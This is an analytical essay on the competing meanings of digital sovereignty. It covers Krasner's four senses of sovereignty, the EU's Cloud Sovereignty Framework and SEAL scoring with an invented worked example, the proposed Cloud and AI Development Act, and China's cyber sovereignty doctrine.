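# Digital sovereignty: its competing meanings and their consequences for AI governance coalitions

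## What sovereignty means, and what changes when it is applied to digital technology

Digital sovereignty is a claim to authority or effective control over digital technology, data or infrastructure. The parties that make this claim mean different things by it. European Union officials mean the freedom to choose among suppliers and to limit dependence on any of them. The Chinese government means a state's right to govern the internet inside its borders. Governments that fund national computing centres mean having computing power on their own soil. Indigenous peoples claim collective authority over data about themselves, while open-source advocates want the freedom to run, inspect and change software and to leave a supplier. All of them now apply the word to artificial intelligence (AI), and governments sign agreements and fund national AI models in its name. Two parties that both want sovereignty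 may want incompatible things, depending on what each means by it.

### Supreme authority within a territory

The French jurist Jean Bodin gave the first extended European account of sovereignty in 1576, during a civil war between Calvinists and a Catholic monarchy. Pierucci (2025), in *Sovereignty in the Digital Era*, quotes Bodin's definition of sovereignty as the "most high, absolute, and perpetual power over the citizens and subjects" of a commonwealth. Bodin wanted a single authority above every other human law because he thought nothing less would hold a divided country together.

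Most later definitions of sovereignty are variants of the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty*: supreme authority within a territory. Someone with authority has a right to command, and others have a duty to obey. A robber with a gun has power over a shopkeeper but no authority. Supreme means that no one has higher authority, so a police chief has authority but is not sovereign. Territory determines who must obey, so people fall under a state's rule because of where they are, whatever their religion, family or tribe.

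Digital technology first strains the territorial part of sovereignty. When someone in Nairobi types a question into a service that a Californian company runs on machines in Ireland, Kenya, the United States and Ireland each have a plausible claim to regulate it. Ruohonen's *The Treachery of Images* (2020) argues more generally that all the classical notions of sovereignty belong to the physical realm and long predate digital technology.

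### Krasner's four senses

The political scientist Stephen Krasner has argued, though, that sovereignty was never tidy, even before computers. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001), he separates four things that people call sovereignty.

Domestic sovereignty concerns the structure of authority inside a state and how well that structure regulates behaviour. For example, voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva agreed in June 2023 to add a right to digital integrity to the cantonal constitution, as Fratini, Hine and colleagues (2024) report in *Digital Sovereignty*. The right includes protection against abusive processing of personal data. Adopting it was an exercise of authority, but domestic sovereignty also involves getting foreign platforms to respect it.

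Interdependence sovereignty is a state's ability to control what crosses its borders. Krasner already listed the internet among the reasons governments could no longer control the movement of knowledge. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of South Korea, whose data protection authority investigated the Chinese AI company DeepSeek for sending Korean users' data abroad without the required safeguards.

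States have international legal sovereignty when they recognize one another as able to make treaties. This requires no technology. Singapore and Rwanda developed an AI guide for small states through a United Nations grouping of 108 countries and presented it at a UN summit in September 2024. Most members of that group will never train a leading AI model, but recognition still gives them a place in the negotiations.

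Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's domestic affairs. Krasner came to prefer the name Vattelian, after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, arguing that the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 had almost nothing to do with the principle, but the older name has stuck. The standard digital example of such outside authority is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that lets US authorities require American cloud companies to hand over data even when it is stored abroad. A hospital in Lyon that rents storage from such a company is subject to French law and, indirectly, to American law.

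Yew and colleagues stretch this sense further to include South Korean anger that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, described the Dokdo islands as disputed between Korea and Japan. This example is harder to accept, because Koreans have no duty to obey a chatbot's answer, however influential or unwelcome it may be. If every foreign influence counted as a breach of Westphalian sovereignty, any state with foreign books in its libraries would lack it.

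A state can have some of the four kinds of sovereignty without the others. Krasner, who calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together," gives three examples. Somalia in the late 1990s could not police its borders, but its Westphalian sovereignty was intact as long as no outside power tried to govern it. The eastern European states of the Cold War had full recognition, but the Soviet Union had deeply penetrated their governments. Members of the European Union used their treaty-making power to set up courts and monetary institutions above themselves. This last case matters most for AI alliances because it shows that a government can willingly give up one kind of sovereignty by exercising another.

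### Authority and capability

The kinds of sovereignty on Krasner's list differ in whether they involve authority, the right to decide, or what he calls control, the capability to carry the decision out. Recognition is a matter of authority, while domestic sovereignty needs both authority and control. Interdependence sovereignty is purely a matter of control, since nobody disputes a state's right to manage its own borders.

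The coronavirus pandemic showed that a state can have authority over a technology without the capability to control it. In 2020 the British government tried to build a contact-tracing app that collected its records centrally. Parliament could have passed any law on the subject, but Apple and Google made the operating systems on almost all British phones, and their interface supported only a decentralised design. On 18 June the government abandoned its centralised design, as Germany and Italy had already done. Floridi's *The Fight for Digital Sovereignty* reports that an Apple director told a webinar that the two companies could disable the system region by region once it was no longer needed. Dependence on the companies changed policy in three large states, but it was not total, since France refused their terms and built its own app.

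Capability can also exist without authority. American intelligence agencies were able to spy on European officials, including the German chancellor Angela Merkel, although nothing in German law gave them the right to do so.

Much writing on the subject shifts between authority and capability without distinguishing them. Floridi, for instance, describes a "corporate digital sovereignty" that large technology companies have in practice. On the Stanford definition this is not sovereignty, because Apple has no right to command the British government, only something the government needs. The distinction matters for policy because a parliament can create authority by passing a law, but not capability. *Unpacking Digital Sovereignty* (Kostis, Strich and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight but cannot itself create the equipment and skills that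 oversight needs.

### The AI stack

A state's capability over AI depends on the AI stack, the layers on which any AI service rests. The bottom layer is energy, which data centres consume in very large amounts. The next is the chips that do the calculations, and the American company Nvidia dominates the market for them. Data centres house and cool the chips. Cloud software divides the machines' time among customers and controls who may log in. Yew and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two thirds of the world cloud computing market. Together, these layers supply compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models.

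The layer above compute is data, the text, images and records from which a model learns. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Some developers keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and anyone with enough compute can run the model, which is then called open-weight. The top layer is applications, such as a chat window, a coding tool or the program that a tax office uses to sort letters.

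Control of one layer does not automatically bring control of the next, because each has its own suppliers, who can refuse to sell. Controlling a lower layer gives a government the valuable power to block whatever runs on top of it, but does not secure its supply. A government that owns the power station and the data centre can switch off a foreign model running there, but that ownership does not enable it to make the model or oblige the foreign company to keep offering it. Similarly, a country whose engineers have trained an excellent model still needs somebody to sell it chips.

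In Sweden, for example, AstraZeneca, Ericsson, Saab and other investors founded Sferical AI to provide AI computing that does not depend on cloud providers from outside Europe. Kostis and colleagues point out that the platform runs on Nvidia hardware. Its owners therefore gain independence in cloud services but still depend on a foreign supplier for chips. This may well be a sensible trade-off, because installed chips would keep working if relations with the United States worsened, while a rented cloud service might not. The "sovereign clouds" that American companies sell in Europe involve a different trade-off, in which customers' data is stored within Europe but the seller can still cut off service and remains subject to the CLOUD Act.

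No one can achieve full digital self-sufficiency from their current position. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Digital Sovereignty* (2026) calls it neither possible nor sensible and suggests a lower standard, that there should be several alternatives to choose from. Those who claim digital sovereignty disagree about whether this standard is achievable and whether meeting it would count as sovereignty.

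### How the term spread after 2013

Some of this vocabulary dates back to at least 1967, when the Science Council of Canada proposed a strategy of "technological sovereignty" to encourage Canadian firms to develop their own technology. For a time in the 1990s, people used the word "sovereignty" to argue against state authority. John Perry Barlow's *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) told governments that they had no authority online, and enthusiasts described cyberspace itself as sovereign.

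In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked classified documents that revealed mass surveillance by the agency and its partners. Other governments responded by asking for a separate digital sphere under exclusive national control. Pohle and Thiel (2020), in *Digital sovereignty*, find this slightly paradoxical, because one might have expected governments to object to any agency holding so much power. Deutsche Telekom proposed "Schengen routing", which would have kept data travelling between European users on European routes, but the proposal failed for lack of political support. Brazil and India considered laws to keep data within their borders but adopted them only in part. Activists who had been running their own servers for years also saw sudden interest in their work.

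A count of publications gives a rough idea of the growth. In *What Does the Notion of “Sovereignty” Mean When Referring to the Digital*, which first appeared in 2019, Couture and Toupin (2020) searched the database ProQuest Central for three terms.

| Term | Before 2011 | 2011–2014 | 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sovereignty | 23 | 812 | 2,548 |
| Digital sovereignty | 6 | 51 | 261 |
| Technological sovereignty | 93 | 107 | 151 |

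These figures combine the academic articles and other publications that Couture and Toupin list separately. Growth in the database cannot explain the whole rise, because the third term would then have risen as steeply as the first two. But the middle period starts two years before Snowden's leak, so the count cannot show how much of the change the leak caused. Fratini and colleagues name the pandemic as a second "catalytic" event. By July 2020 the German government was promising to make digital sovereignty a leitmotif of European digital policy.

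### Is the concept usable?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks the idea of sovereignty in cyberspace should be abandoned. His *Against Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2019) treats cyberspace as a global commons comparable to the high seas. The internet's protocols are open to all and do not represent states or borders. Many separate owners run the networks, and non-state bodies administer the unique addresses the networks depend on. In the Internet Governance Project's *Hague keynote sovereignty in cyberspace* (2020), Mueller describes governments as attempting "alignment", which means making authority over networks match national jurisdictions. He says they have some leverage over companies on their soil but much less over what happens once users are connected. He thinks success would be a disaster because it would create digital islands, reduce trade and communication,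 and give more power to rulers who want to control what people read.

Pohle and Thiel reply that this internet has largely gone. Companies have filled it with walled gardens, where they can observe and steer what passes through. They argue that when a few platforms decide what people find, the openness of the underlying protocols matters little, and the threat to democratic self-government comes from the platforms. Johannes Thumfart, who defends digital sovereignty, has also criticized Mueller for presenting liberalism as a necessary result of the technology. Mueller replies convincingly in the Internet Governance Project's *The debate on sovereignty in cyberspace* (2024) that he regards liberalism as a normative position. If the technology guaranteed it, he says, he would have no reason to write against sovereignty.

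Pohle and Thiel's reply is stronger for AI than it was for the internet. Unlike a protocol, a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) typically belongs to a company, which runs it on chips in physical data centres. A government with jurisdiction over the company or the data centre can exert control over the model, so the comparison with the high seas fits AI poorly. Mueller's warning about cost still applies, however, because forty countries each building the same stack would waste a great deal of money.

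Writers who keep the concept of sovereignty define it differently. Floridi defines it as legitimate controlling power, and control comes in degrees. States can pool or transfer it, and a state that gives some to the European Union does not thereby lose its sovereignty. This definition suits a world in which nobody owns the whole technology stack, but it gives up the idea of supremacy. In the Stanford entry, a state may be sovereign over defence and not over its currency, but someone must have final authority within each field. Two governments can share influence over a data centre, for example, but they cannot both have the final say on whether to shut it down. Although Floridi supports digital sovereignty, he warns that the national version can easily become "digital statism", with protected champions and hopes of copying foreign successes at home.

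Pohle and Thiel treat digital sovereignty as a discursive practice in which politicians invoke sovereignty, usually as an aspiration, to justify a policy. Couture and Toupin draw on a similar theory, according to which people assert sovereignty when someone contests their power and don't mention it otherwise. That would explain why the term never caught on in the United States, which has the most influence over how the internet is run. Mueller finds this kind of analysis evasive because calling sovereignty a construction doesn't explain why some claims win recognition and others fail. He thinks the answer is nearly always effective control of a territory. He is right to ask for an explanation, though Pohle and Thiel partly provide one when they trace the new claims to surveillance and corporate power.

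The more damaging complaint is that almost any digital policy could be justified in the name of digital sovereignty, as the Weizenbaum Institute observes. Kostis and colleagues (2026) still find no solid conceptual foundation for the term. *Sovereign AI, the fragmented internet, data crawlers, and the opacity of consent* (Couture, Toupin and Borbach, 2025) calls it a "boundary object", a notion that different groups can share without agreeing on its content. Toupin and Couture do not deny that the term is muddled, but they defend keeping it on political grounds, arguing that a group that declines to assert its own sovereignty strengthens somebody else's. This is a good reason for a group to claim sovereignty, but it does not justify leaving the claim vague.

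### Four questions

Any claim to digital sovereignty is much clearer when it specifies who is sovereign, over which data or layer of the stack, against whom, and by what means. Schengen routing would have given European states control over the path that data takes between European users. It was directed against foreign intelligence services and relied on a rule about which exchange points traffic may pass through. Because the rule covered only the path, it would have done nothing about a European who stored the same data with an American company.

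People tend to leave out the third question, though it is often the most important. A law that requires companies to store data in their home country may protect it from foreign spies but also give the domestic police easier access to it. Pohle and Thiel say many observers suspect this second motive but few governments state it. Fratini and colleagues reviewed 271 articles on how states pursue digital sovereignty and sorted the results into four models. Six of the 19 kinds of measure they identified, including control over data and securing infrastructure, appear in all four models, but none of the eight underlying values does. A government's measures are therefore weak evidence of what it means by sovereignty, and two governments with nearly identical programmes may be trying to protect different people from different threats.

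## The European Union: freedom to choose and limit dependence

European Union governments have defined digital sovereignty in writing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has also built a system for scoring it and bought cloud services according to the scores. Anyone can compare the definition with the purchases, so the European claim is easier to check than most.

### The Berlin Declaration

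All 27 member states signed the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) at a summit in Berlin on 18 November. The Berlin Declaration is a political commitment with no legal force. It defines digital sovereignty as the ability of the EU and its member states "to act autonomously and to freely choose their own solutions", while benefiting from collaboration with global partners "when possible". The signatories share an understanding that member states should be able to regulate their digital infrastructure, data and technologies, and that individuals, businesses and institutions in Europe should be able to make their own decisions about digital systems "without undue reliance on external actors".

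This definition gives sovereignty to the Union, its members, and the people and companies inside them. It includes both authority, meaning the power to regulate, and capability, meaning not having to rely on someone else. The most important word is "undue", because the signatories accept that Europe will go on using foreign technology and call self-sufficiency "neither realistic nor desirable". They want to be able to act independently "where it matters most", such as in protecting Europe's most sensitive data from outside interference.

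They also deny twice that this is protectionism, writing that digital sovereignty "does not mean isolation or protectionism" and that Europe should stay open to partners that share its values.

France and Germany, the two governments that launched the summit, did not accept all of this wording. The main text commits the signatories to strengthening digital sovereignty "in an open manner". In a footnote, the two governments cite conclusions that all 27 national leaders had endorsed on 23 October 2025 and call "instead" for a shared ambition to strengthen digital sovereignty and an open digital ecosystem. The footnote is in garbled English and gives no reason for the change, but the change could matter. "In an open manner" limits how Europe may pursue sovereignty, and a foreign company could quote it against a rule that shut it out. "An open digital ecosystem" describes the result, and could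 mean open standards and open software, which are compatible with keeping foreign companies out of some contracts.

Germany's name on that footnote is more surprising than France's. Propp recounts in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) that France had urged an industrial policy for cloud computing for more than five years, while Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark had resisted it on free-market grounds. By 2026 most of the sceptics had changed their minds.

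The legal scholar Michal Czerniawski argues in Verfassungsblog's *EU's Digital Sovereignty and the Rights-Based Imperative* (2025) that the Declaration misses the core of sovereignty. It concentrates on building chips, clouds and models, he says, and neglects fundamental rights and the enforcement of EU law. He expects a company facing conflicting demands from two legal systems to obey whichever can punish it more credibly, so European rules without enforcement would lose. This is slightly unfair, since the signatories do mention "setting and enforcing our own legal framework". But they make no specific commitment to enforcement, and a European data centre would not by itself make an American company obey a European regulator.

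### The CLOUD Act and the "kill switch"

European officials have two main fears about American cloud companies. One is that the US government will read European data. The CLOUD Act gives it a legal means to do so, and Europe uses American providers for most of its cloud computing. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Since 2019, the EU and the US have been negotiating a procedure for obtaining evidence in criminal cases, but Propp reports that the talks have stalled under the second Trump administration. The Dutch government recently blocked an American takeover of the company that operates the Dutch national ID system, citing the CLOUD Act as one reason.

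The other fear is that the US government will order a company to stop serving someone in Europe, a power European politicians call the kill switch. In February 2025 the Trump administration sanctioned senior officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. The officials lost access to Visa and Mastercard payments and to Amazon, Airbnb and Booking.com. These were consumer services, but American sanctions law could oblige a cloud company to cut off a customer too.

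The two fears need different remedies. If a hospital encrypts its stored records and keeps the only key, its cloud provider cannot hand over readable records in response to an American court order. But encryption does not help if the provider switches off the service.

European governments also use extraterritorial laws, which apply to people, companies or data outside a state's territory. Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can all compel companies to produce evidence held abroad, as Propp points out, and EU sanctions have led an American cloud company to suspend a customer outside the EU. European ownership also does not fully protect data from foreign authorities. Canadian prosecutors have ordered OVH, the largest French cloud company, to supply data for a criminal case, and OVH acknowledges that it complies with the CLOUD Act. Europe's complaint therefore makes most sense as one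 about dependence, because many countries have laws that reach abroad, but few have companies that so many foreign hospitals and ministries would struggle to replace.

### Eight objectives and five levels

The European Commission first had to quantify sovereignty when buying cloud services. In October 2025 it invited bids to supply the EU's own institutions, and it judged the bidders by its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which assigns a weight to each of eight objectives.

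| Objective | Weight | What the evaluators look at |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Who controls and finances the provider, and whether the service would survive a withdrawal of vendor support |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Exposure to foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act |
| Data and AI | 10% | Who holds the encryption keys, where the data stays, and who develops and hosts the AI models |
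| Operational | 15% | Whether staff in the EU can run the service alone, and how easily customers can leave |
| Supply chain | 20% | Where the hardware and software come from |
| Technology | 15% | Open standards, open licences and European independence in high-performance computing |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Certificates, security teams in the EU and the ability to fix flaws without a foreign vendor |
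| Environmental sustainability | 5% | Energy efficiency, low-carbon power and reuse of equipment |

The last objective looks out of place, because a provider's disclosure of its carbon emissions has little to do with who controls the provider. The Commission justifies including it by citing Europe's dependence on energy and scarce raw materials.

For each objective, evaluators also assign a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL.

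| Level | Name in 2025 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | No sovereignty | Non-EU parties have exclusive control, under non-EU law |
| SEAL-1 | Jurisdictional sovereignty | EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and non-EU parties still have exclusive control |
| SEAL-2 | Data sovereignty | EU law is enforceable, but material dependencies remain and non-EU parties have indirect control |
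| SEAL-3 | Digital resilience | EU actors have meaningful but not full influence, and non-EU parties have marginal control |
| SEAL-4 | Full digital sovereignty | The EU has complete control, only EU law applies, and there are no critical non-EU dependencies |

The later implementation guidance to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* gives the rule for combining the grades. A provider's overall level is the lowest level it reaches on any objective. The buyer chooses a minimum level and rejects every bidder below it. Evaluators use the weighted score only to compare the remaining bidders. To calculate it, they divide the points a bidder earned on each objective by the maximum available, multiply by the objective's weight, and add up the eight results. The score counts towards the bid's quality mark, so the bidder with the best sovereignty score can still lose on other grounds.

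The lowest-level rule is sensible because doing well on one objective doesn't make up for doing badly on another. Under a simple average, solar panels on the roof of a data centre would slightly offset the effect of a foreign court order.

However, the numbers depend heavily on judgement. Bidders answer 43 questions about themselves, and the Commission admits that checking the answers took its evaluators significant effort. Other public bodies that adopt the framework may change how many points each answer earns. The framework gives buyers a common questionnaire, which is useful but falls well short of a measurement in the ordinary sense, despite the Commission's announcement that digital sovereignty has become measurable.

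### A worked example

The companies and scores in this example are invented. Aster is a European-owned cloud provider with a large business in the United States, which exposes it to American court orders. It earns 90% of the available points and reaches SEAL-3 on each of seven objectives, but on the legal objective it earns only 20% and reaches SEAL-1. Its competitor Birch does business only in Europe. Birch is technically weaker, earning 75% of the points on each of the eight objectives, but it reaches SEAL-3 on all of them.

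The seven objectives on which Aster is strong have a combined weight of 90, so they contribute 0.9 × 90 = 81 to its score. The legal objective contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2. Aster's total is 83 and Birch's is 75. But Aster's overall level is SEAL-1, the lowest it has on any objective, so if the buyer has set a minimum of SEAL-2, Aster is disqualified despite its higher score.

If Aster moved its European business into a separate company, isolated from the American one, it would have one of the characteristics that the guidance lists for SEAL-2 on the legal objective. If evaluators then gave Aster SEAL-2 and 40% of the legal points, the results would change.

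| | Aster, before | Aster, after | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the seven other objectives | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Points on the legal objective | 20% | 40% | 75% |
| Sovereignty score | 83 | 85 | 75 |
| Overall level | SEAL-1 | SEAL-2 | SEAL-3 |
| Result with a minimum of SEAL-2 | Rejected | Qualifies, higher score | Qualifies, lower score |

Aster now has a higher sovereignty score than Birch, although Birch has the higher level of sovereignty. CISPE, a trade association of European cloud providers, raised a similar concern before the Commission chose its suppliers. According to The Next Web's *EU awards its €180 million sovereign cloud contract to four European providers* (2026), critics including CISPE argued that a weight of 10% for legal jurisdiction could let well-resourced foreign companies score well despite failing on the most fundamental criterion. The Commission says the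 weight is low because the procurement procedure already contains significant legal safeguards.

CISPE's criticism is right about how eligible bidders are ranked but wrong about who can enter the competition, since a bidder below the minimum cannot qualify, whatever its score. A buyer worried about foreign courts should therefore ignore the weights and raise the minimum to SEAL-3, which would exclude Aster in both versions of the example.

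### The April 2026 award

The Commission set its own minimum at SEAL-2. In April 2026 it chose four suppliers from whom EU institutions can buy up to €180 million of cloud services over six years (European Commission, *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement*, 2026). Three reached SEAL-3: the German company STACKIT, the French company Scaleway, and a partnership of Luxembourg's Post Telecom with the French companies OVHcloud and CleverCloud. The fourth, a group led by the Belgian company Proximus, reached only SEAL-2. It uses services from S3NS, a joint venture in which the French defence company Thales has the controlling stake and Google Cloud supplies the underlying technology.

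The Commission defended the choice by saying that non-European technology can reach the minimum level of sovereignty if European companies operate it within a strict framework. The Next Web says this distinguishes sovereign operation from sovereign technology, with strict operational governance making up for foreign ownership.

Under the European Commission's guidance, a service rated SEAL-2 on the strategic objective would keep running if its underlying supplier cut off access, but it would lose updates and security patches. If Google had to stop supplying S3NS, customers might notice nothing for the first week, but after a year without patches they would be running sensitive systems on software with known flaws. The Commission's announcement says the winners "cannot be blocked by a non-EU third party", which is hard to reconcile with its own definition of SEAL-2 as indirect control by non-EU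 parties.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has run into the same problem. It certifies cloud services under a scheme called SecNumCloud, whose criteria have included immunity from extraterritorial laws such as the CLOUD Act since 2022. The law firm Hogan Lovells writes in *The EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* that ANSSI has acknowledged the limits of certifying French companies that still depend on American companies' technology, and gives as examples S3NS and Bleu, a similar service built on Microsoft technology.

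The award still fits the Berlin Declaration fairly well. The signatories wanted freedom to choose and no undue reliance. An EU agency can now choose Google's technology under European management, and three other suppliers also hold contracts. An agency that cannot tolerate a long interruption should pick one of those three.

No winner reached SEAL-4, which according to the Commission requires a European supply chain from chips to software. In its guidance, the Commission concedes that SEAL-4 is "not today relevant" because Europe already depends on foreign chips and hardware. It suggests relaxing the level, at least temporarily, so that the scale can better distinguish between providers, especially in their vulnerability to hostile takeovers. This would make the scale more useful to buyers, but it would also give the label "full digital sovereignty" to services that run on foreign chips.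 The Commission has already renamed SEAL-3, from "Digital Resilience" in 2025 to "Technological Sovereignty" in the guidance.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The framework applied to one purchase by the EU's own institutions. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would extend the approach to public authorities across the Union. The proposal has four "assurance levels", which do not match the SEAL numbers. Each level includes the requirements of those below it. The estimates of how many public contracts would fall under each level are the Commission's, as reported by Propp.

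| Level | Main requirement | Estimated share of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company established in the EU, which may be a subsidiary of an American one, hosts the data on servers in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before anyone has exploited them | About 70% |
| 2 | The provider shows that no foreign state can access the data or switch off the service | 20% |
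| 3 | No foreign state or foreign company controls the provider | Less than 10% |
| 4 | No foreign state controls the software components, and the provider holds a European cybersecurity certificate of the highest grade | About 1%, mainly defence |

National governments would assess risks to decide which level each of their activities needs, and the Commission would supervise and be able to intervene. The main candidates for the higher levels are defence, policing, border management and the courts. Separate award criteria would let authorities give credit for value added within the EU, and common purchasing would be designed to create openings for smaller European providers.

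The proposed law deals with the chip problem by leaving hardware out of the assessment. A cloud that runs on American chips could therefore reach level 4, although the same chips make SEAL-4 unattainable. The Commission has put chips in a separate proposal, the Chips Act 2. This division is workable, but a level 4 certificate would not show whether the provider could replace its chips if foreign deliveries stopped.

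S3NS might do better under the new levels than the old ones. Level 3 depends on who controls the provider, and Thales controls S3NS. If S3NS could also show that no foreign state can access its data or shut it down, its dependence on Google's software might not stop it until level 4. Hogan Lovells describes that dependence as the gap level 4 is meant to close.

There are two exceptions. Article 30 lets an authority use a provider below the required level when no adequate alternative exists. Article 18 opens level 3 to providers from "associated third countries" that meet three conditions. The Commission must have found that the country protects personal data adequately, the country must not force providers to hand over certain protected non-personal data, and it must not force them to disrupt their services, including through sanctions. The United States meets the first condition for commercial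 data transfers. It would probably fail the third as long as its sanctions law works as it did against the court in The Hague.

Earlier attempts to write such criteria into European rules failed. A draft EU certification scheme for cloud services included criteria for immunity from foreign law, but they were removed when member states could not agree. The Commission has now included such criteria in a proposed binding regulation, which needs approval from both Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit.

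At the start of November 2026, national governments and members of Parliament were still preparing their positions on the act, as Ströbele Romero reported in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (2026). The same article describes the Commission's recent turn away from building frontier models and its other route to independence, very large data centres called AI gigafactories. On 11 November, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of Parliament wanted the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry compete. Connect Europe, the telecom operators' association, welcomed the general direction of a draft report in Parliament but urged caution about imposing mandatory sovereignty requirements on private operators of critical services, according to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges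 caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*. The act could therefore still extend well beyond public contracts.

### Is the law too weak?

EuroStack, a campaign for European-built technology, thinks the proposal wastes an opportunity. It had hoped the Commission would steer part of public demand towards European suppliers. EuroStack concedes in *EC’s Tech Sovereignty Package* that this would not have moved large sums, but argues that it would have sent an important signal, including to private buyers. "We ended up with nothing of the sort," it writes. EuroStack preferred the Commission's earlier framework, which at least awarded contracts according to the levels.

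In Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion analyse the text and similarly expect the law to preserve the status quo. An activity qualifies for the higher levels only if it contributes to "the preservation of public order", which leaves about 70% of public-sector activities at level 1. They also warn that the levels could cap what authorities may demand. A city might then be unable to require a level 3 cloud for its school records, even though Europe's governments define the policy as freedom to choose.

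The Commission's figures support the charge of weakness if the aim is to build up European competitors. OVHcloud has estimated that it needs 15% of Europe's public-sector procurement closed to foreign competition to reach a competitive scale. Levels 3 and 4, which exclude foreign-controlled providers, would cover at most about 11% of contracts. The comparison is rough, because a few defence contracts may be worth more than many small ones, and OVHcloud has an interest in a high estimate. Still, the protected part of the market looks small even before authorities use the exceptions.

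The two sides' expectations differ most over level 2, which would cover another fifth of contracts. An American company that sells directly to a ministry would struggle to qualify, since it cannot promise to disobey the CLOUD Act or a sanctions order, but Warso and Irion expect "sovereign cloud" arrangements involving the big American companies to pass. Around 90% of contracts will remain open to American technology in some form if evaluators accept such arrangements at level 2, and about 70% if they don't.

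Even level 1 may be harder for American companies to meet than its critics assume. American law requires companies to report some software vulnerabilities to the government, and Propp thinks this could conflict with the guarantee that level 1 requires. The strongest argument for the proposal is that a modest binding rule may achieve more than a strict one that never passes, since the member states have already failed once to agree on immunity from foreign law.

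### Is it protectionism?

Foreign companies make the opposite complaint. Industry associations representing technology companies from the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia have asked EU governments to make the proposal non-discriminatory and open to trading partners. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) finds that most stakeholders who consider the proposal discriminatory are from outside the EU, while several EU stakeholders support it.

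The Commission replies that its criteria are non-discriminatory and that companies from partner countries can enter the market if they meet the required level. Before the proposal came out, a senior official said it was intended to define and measure sovereignty, not to exclude companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU cloud law faces strong lobbying despite momentum, senior official says* (2026). Defenders can also point out that FedRAMP, the American government's system for deciding which cloud services may handle federal data, has graded levels too. But foreign companies can qualify for FedRAMP's highest level, while the European proposal bars them from level 4 outright.

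A fair test of a rule is whether it excludes companies for the risk they pose or for where they come from. Level 2 passes as written. Its criterion is whether a foreign state can reach the data or stop the service, which is as awkward a question for OVHcloud, given its Canadian court order, as for Microsoft. If evaluators approve European companies without asking that question, the charge of protectionism will be justified. Level 3 uses foreign control as a proxy for foreign legal risk, and Article 18 offers a way to correct the resulting mistakes. For instance, a Japanese-owned provider could qualify if the Commission recognised Japan as an associated country. Level 4 has no such correction, although few governments, if any, completely ignore who owns the seller when they buy their most sensitive defence systems.

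The award criteria for value added in the EU are harder to defend as security measures, as is the Berlin Declaration's recommendation to use public procurement to support the "market share of EU suppliers". Buying from home companies to increase their market share is protectionism in the ordinary sense of the word. The signatories would do better to admit this and argue that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The right to switch providers, which the EU's Data Act already guarantees, is of little use to customers who have no good alternative.

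So far there is only scattered evidence on whether protection produces good alternatives. France keeps its residents' health records in the Health Data Hub, a database that runs on Microsoft's cloud. In 2023 the French data protection authority and the courts concluded that only Microsoft had the technical and operational ability to run it. France has since decided to move the database to a French provider.

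## China: state authority within national borders

The Chinese government claims cyber sovereignty, a state's right to govern the internet and digital technology within its borders without outside interference. The concept first addressed who may make rules for a network that crosses borders. Chinese leaders took up dependence on foreign suppliers later, whereas the Berlin Declaration starts from Europe's dependence on them.

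### Three claims in four texts

The Chinese government set out the idea in a June 2010 white paper: "Within Chinese territory the Internet is under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty" (China Daily, *White paper on the Internet in China*, 2010, English text). Foreigners and foreign companies on Chinese soil may use the internet but must obey Chinese law. The government also wanted all countries to have equal rights in administering the internet's basic resources, and wanted a new United Nations body to oversee it.

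President Xi Jinping gave the idea its standard form in December 2015 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (2015) lists "respect for cyber sovereignty" as the first of four principles for reforming how the world runs the internet. The government later applied the same thinking to AI in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) and in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), released at a conference China hosted that July.

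The four texts contain three separate claims.

| Claim | On the internet (2010, 2015) | On AI (2023, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| A right to regulate at home | Each state chooses its own internet policies and model of regulation | Anyone supplying AI to another country must strictly obey that country's laws |
| A duty on others not to interfere | No "cyber hegemony", no meddling in internal affairs, no support for cyber activities that harm another state's security | No use of AI to manipulate opinion or disturb another country's social order, and no exclusive groups that obstruct its AI development |
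| Equal standing in making international rules | Equal participation by all states, with a UN body in charge | Equal rights and equal rules for all states, with the UN as the main channel |

These claims roughly match domestic, Westphalian and international legal sovereignty in Krasner's list, and a government can accept one without the others. The United States, for example, regulates its own technology companies and objects to foreign hacking, but has long opposed giving a UN body control of the internet's addresses.

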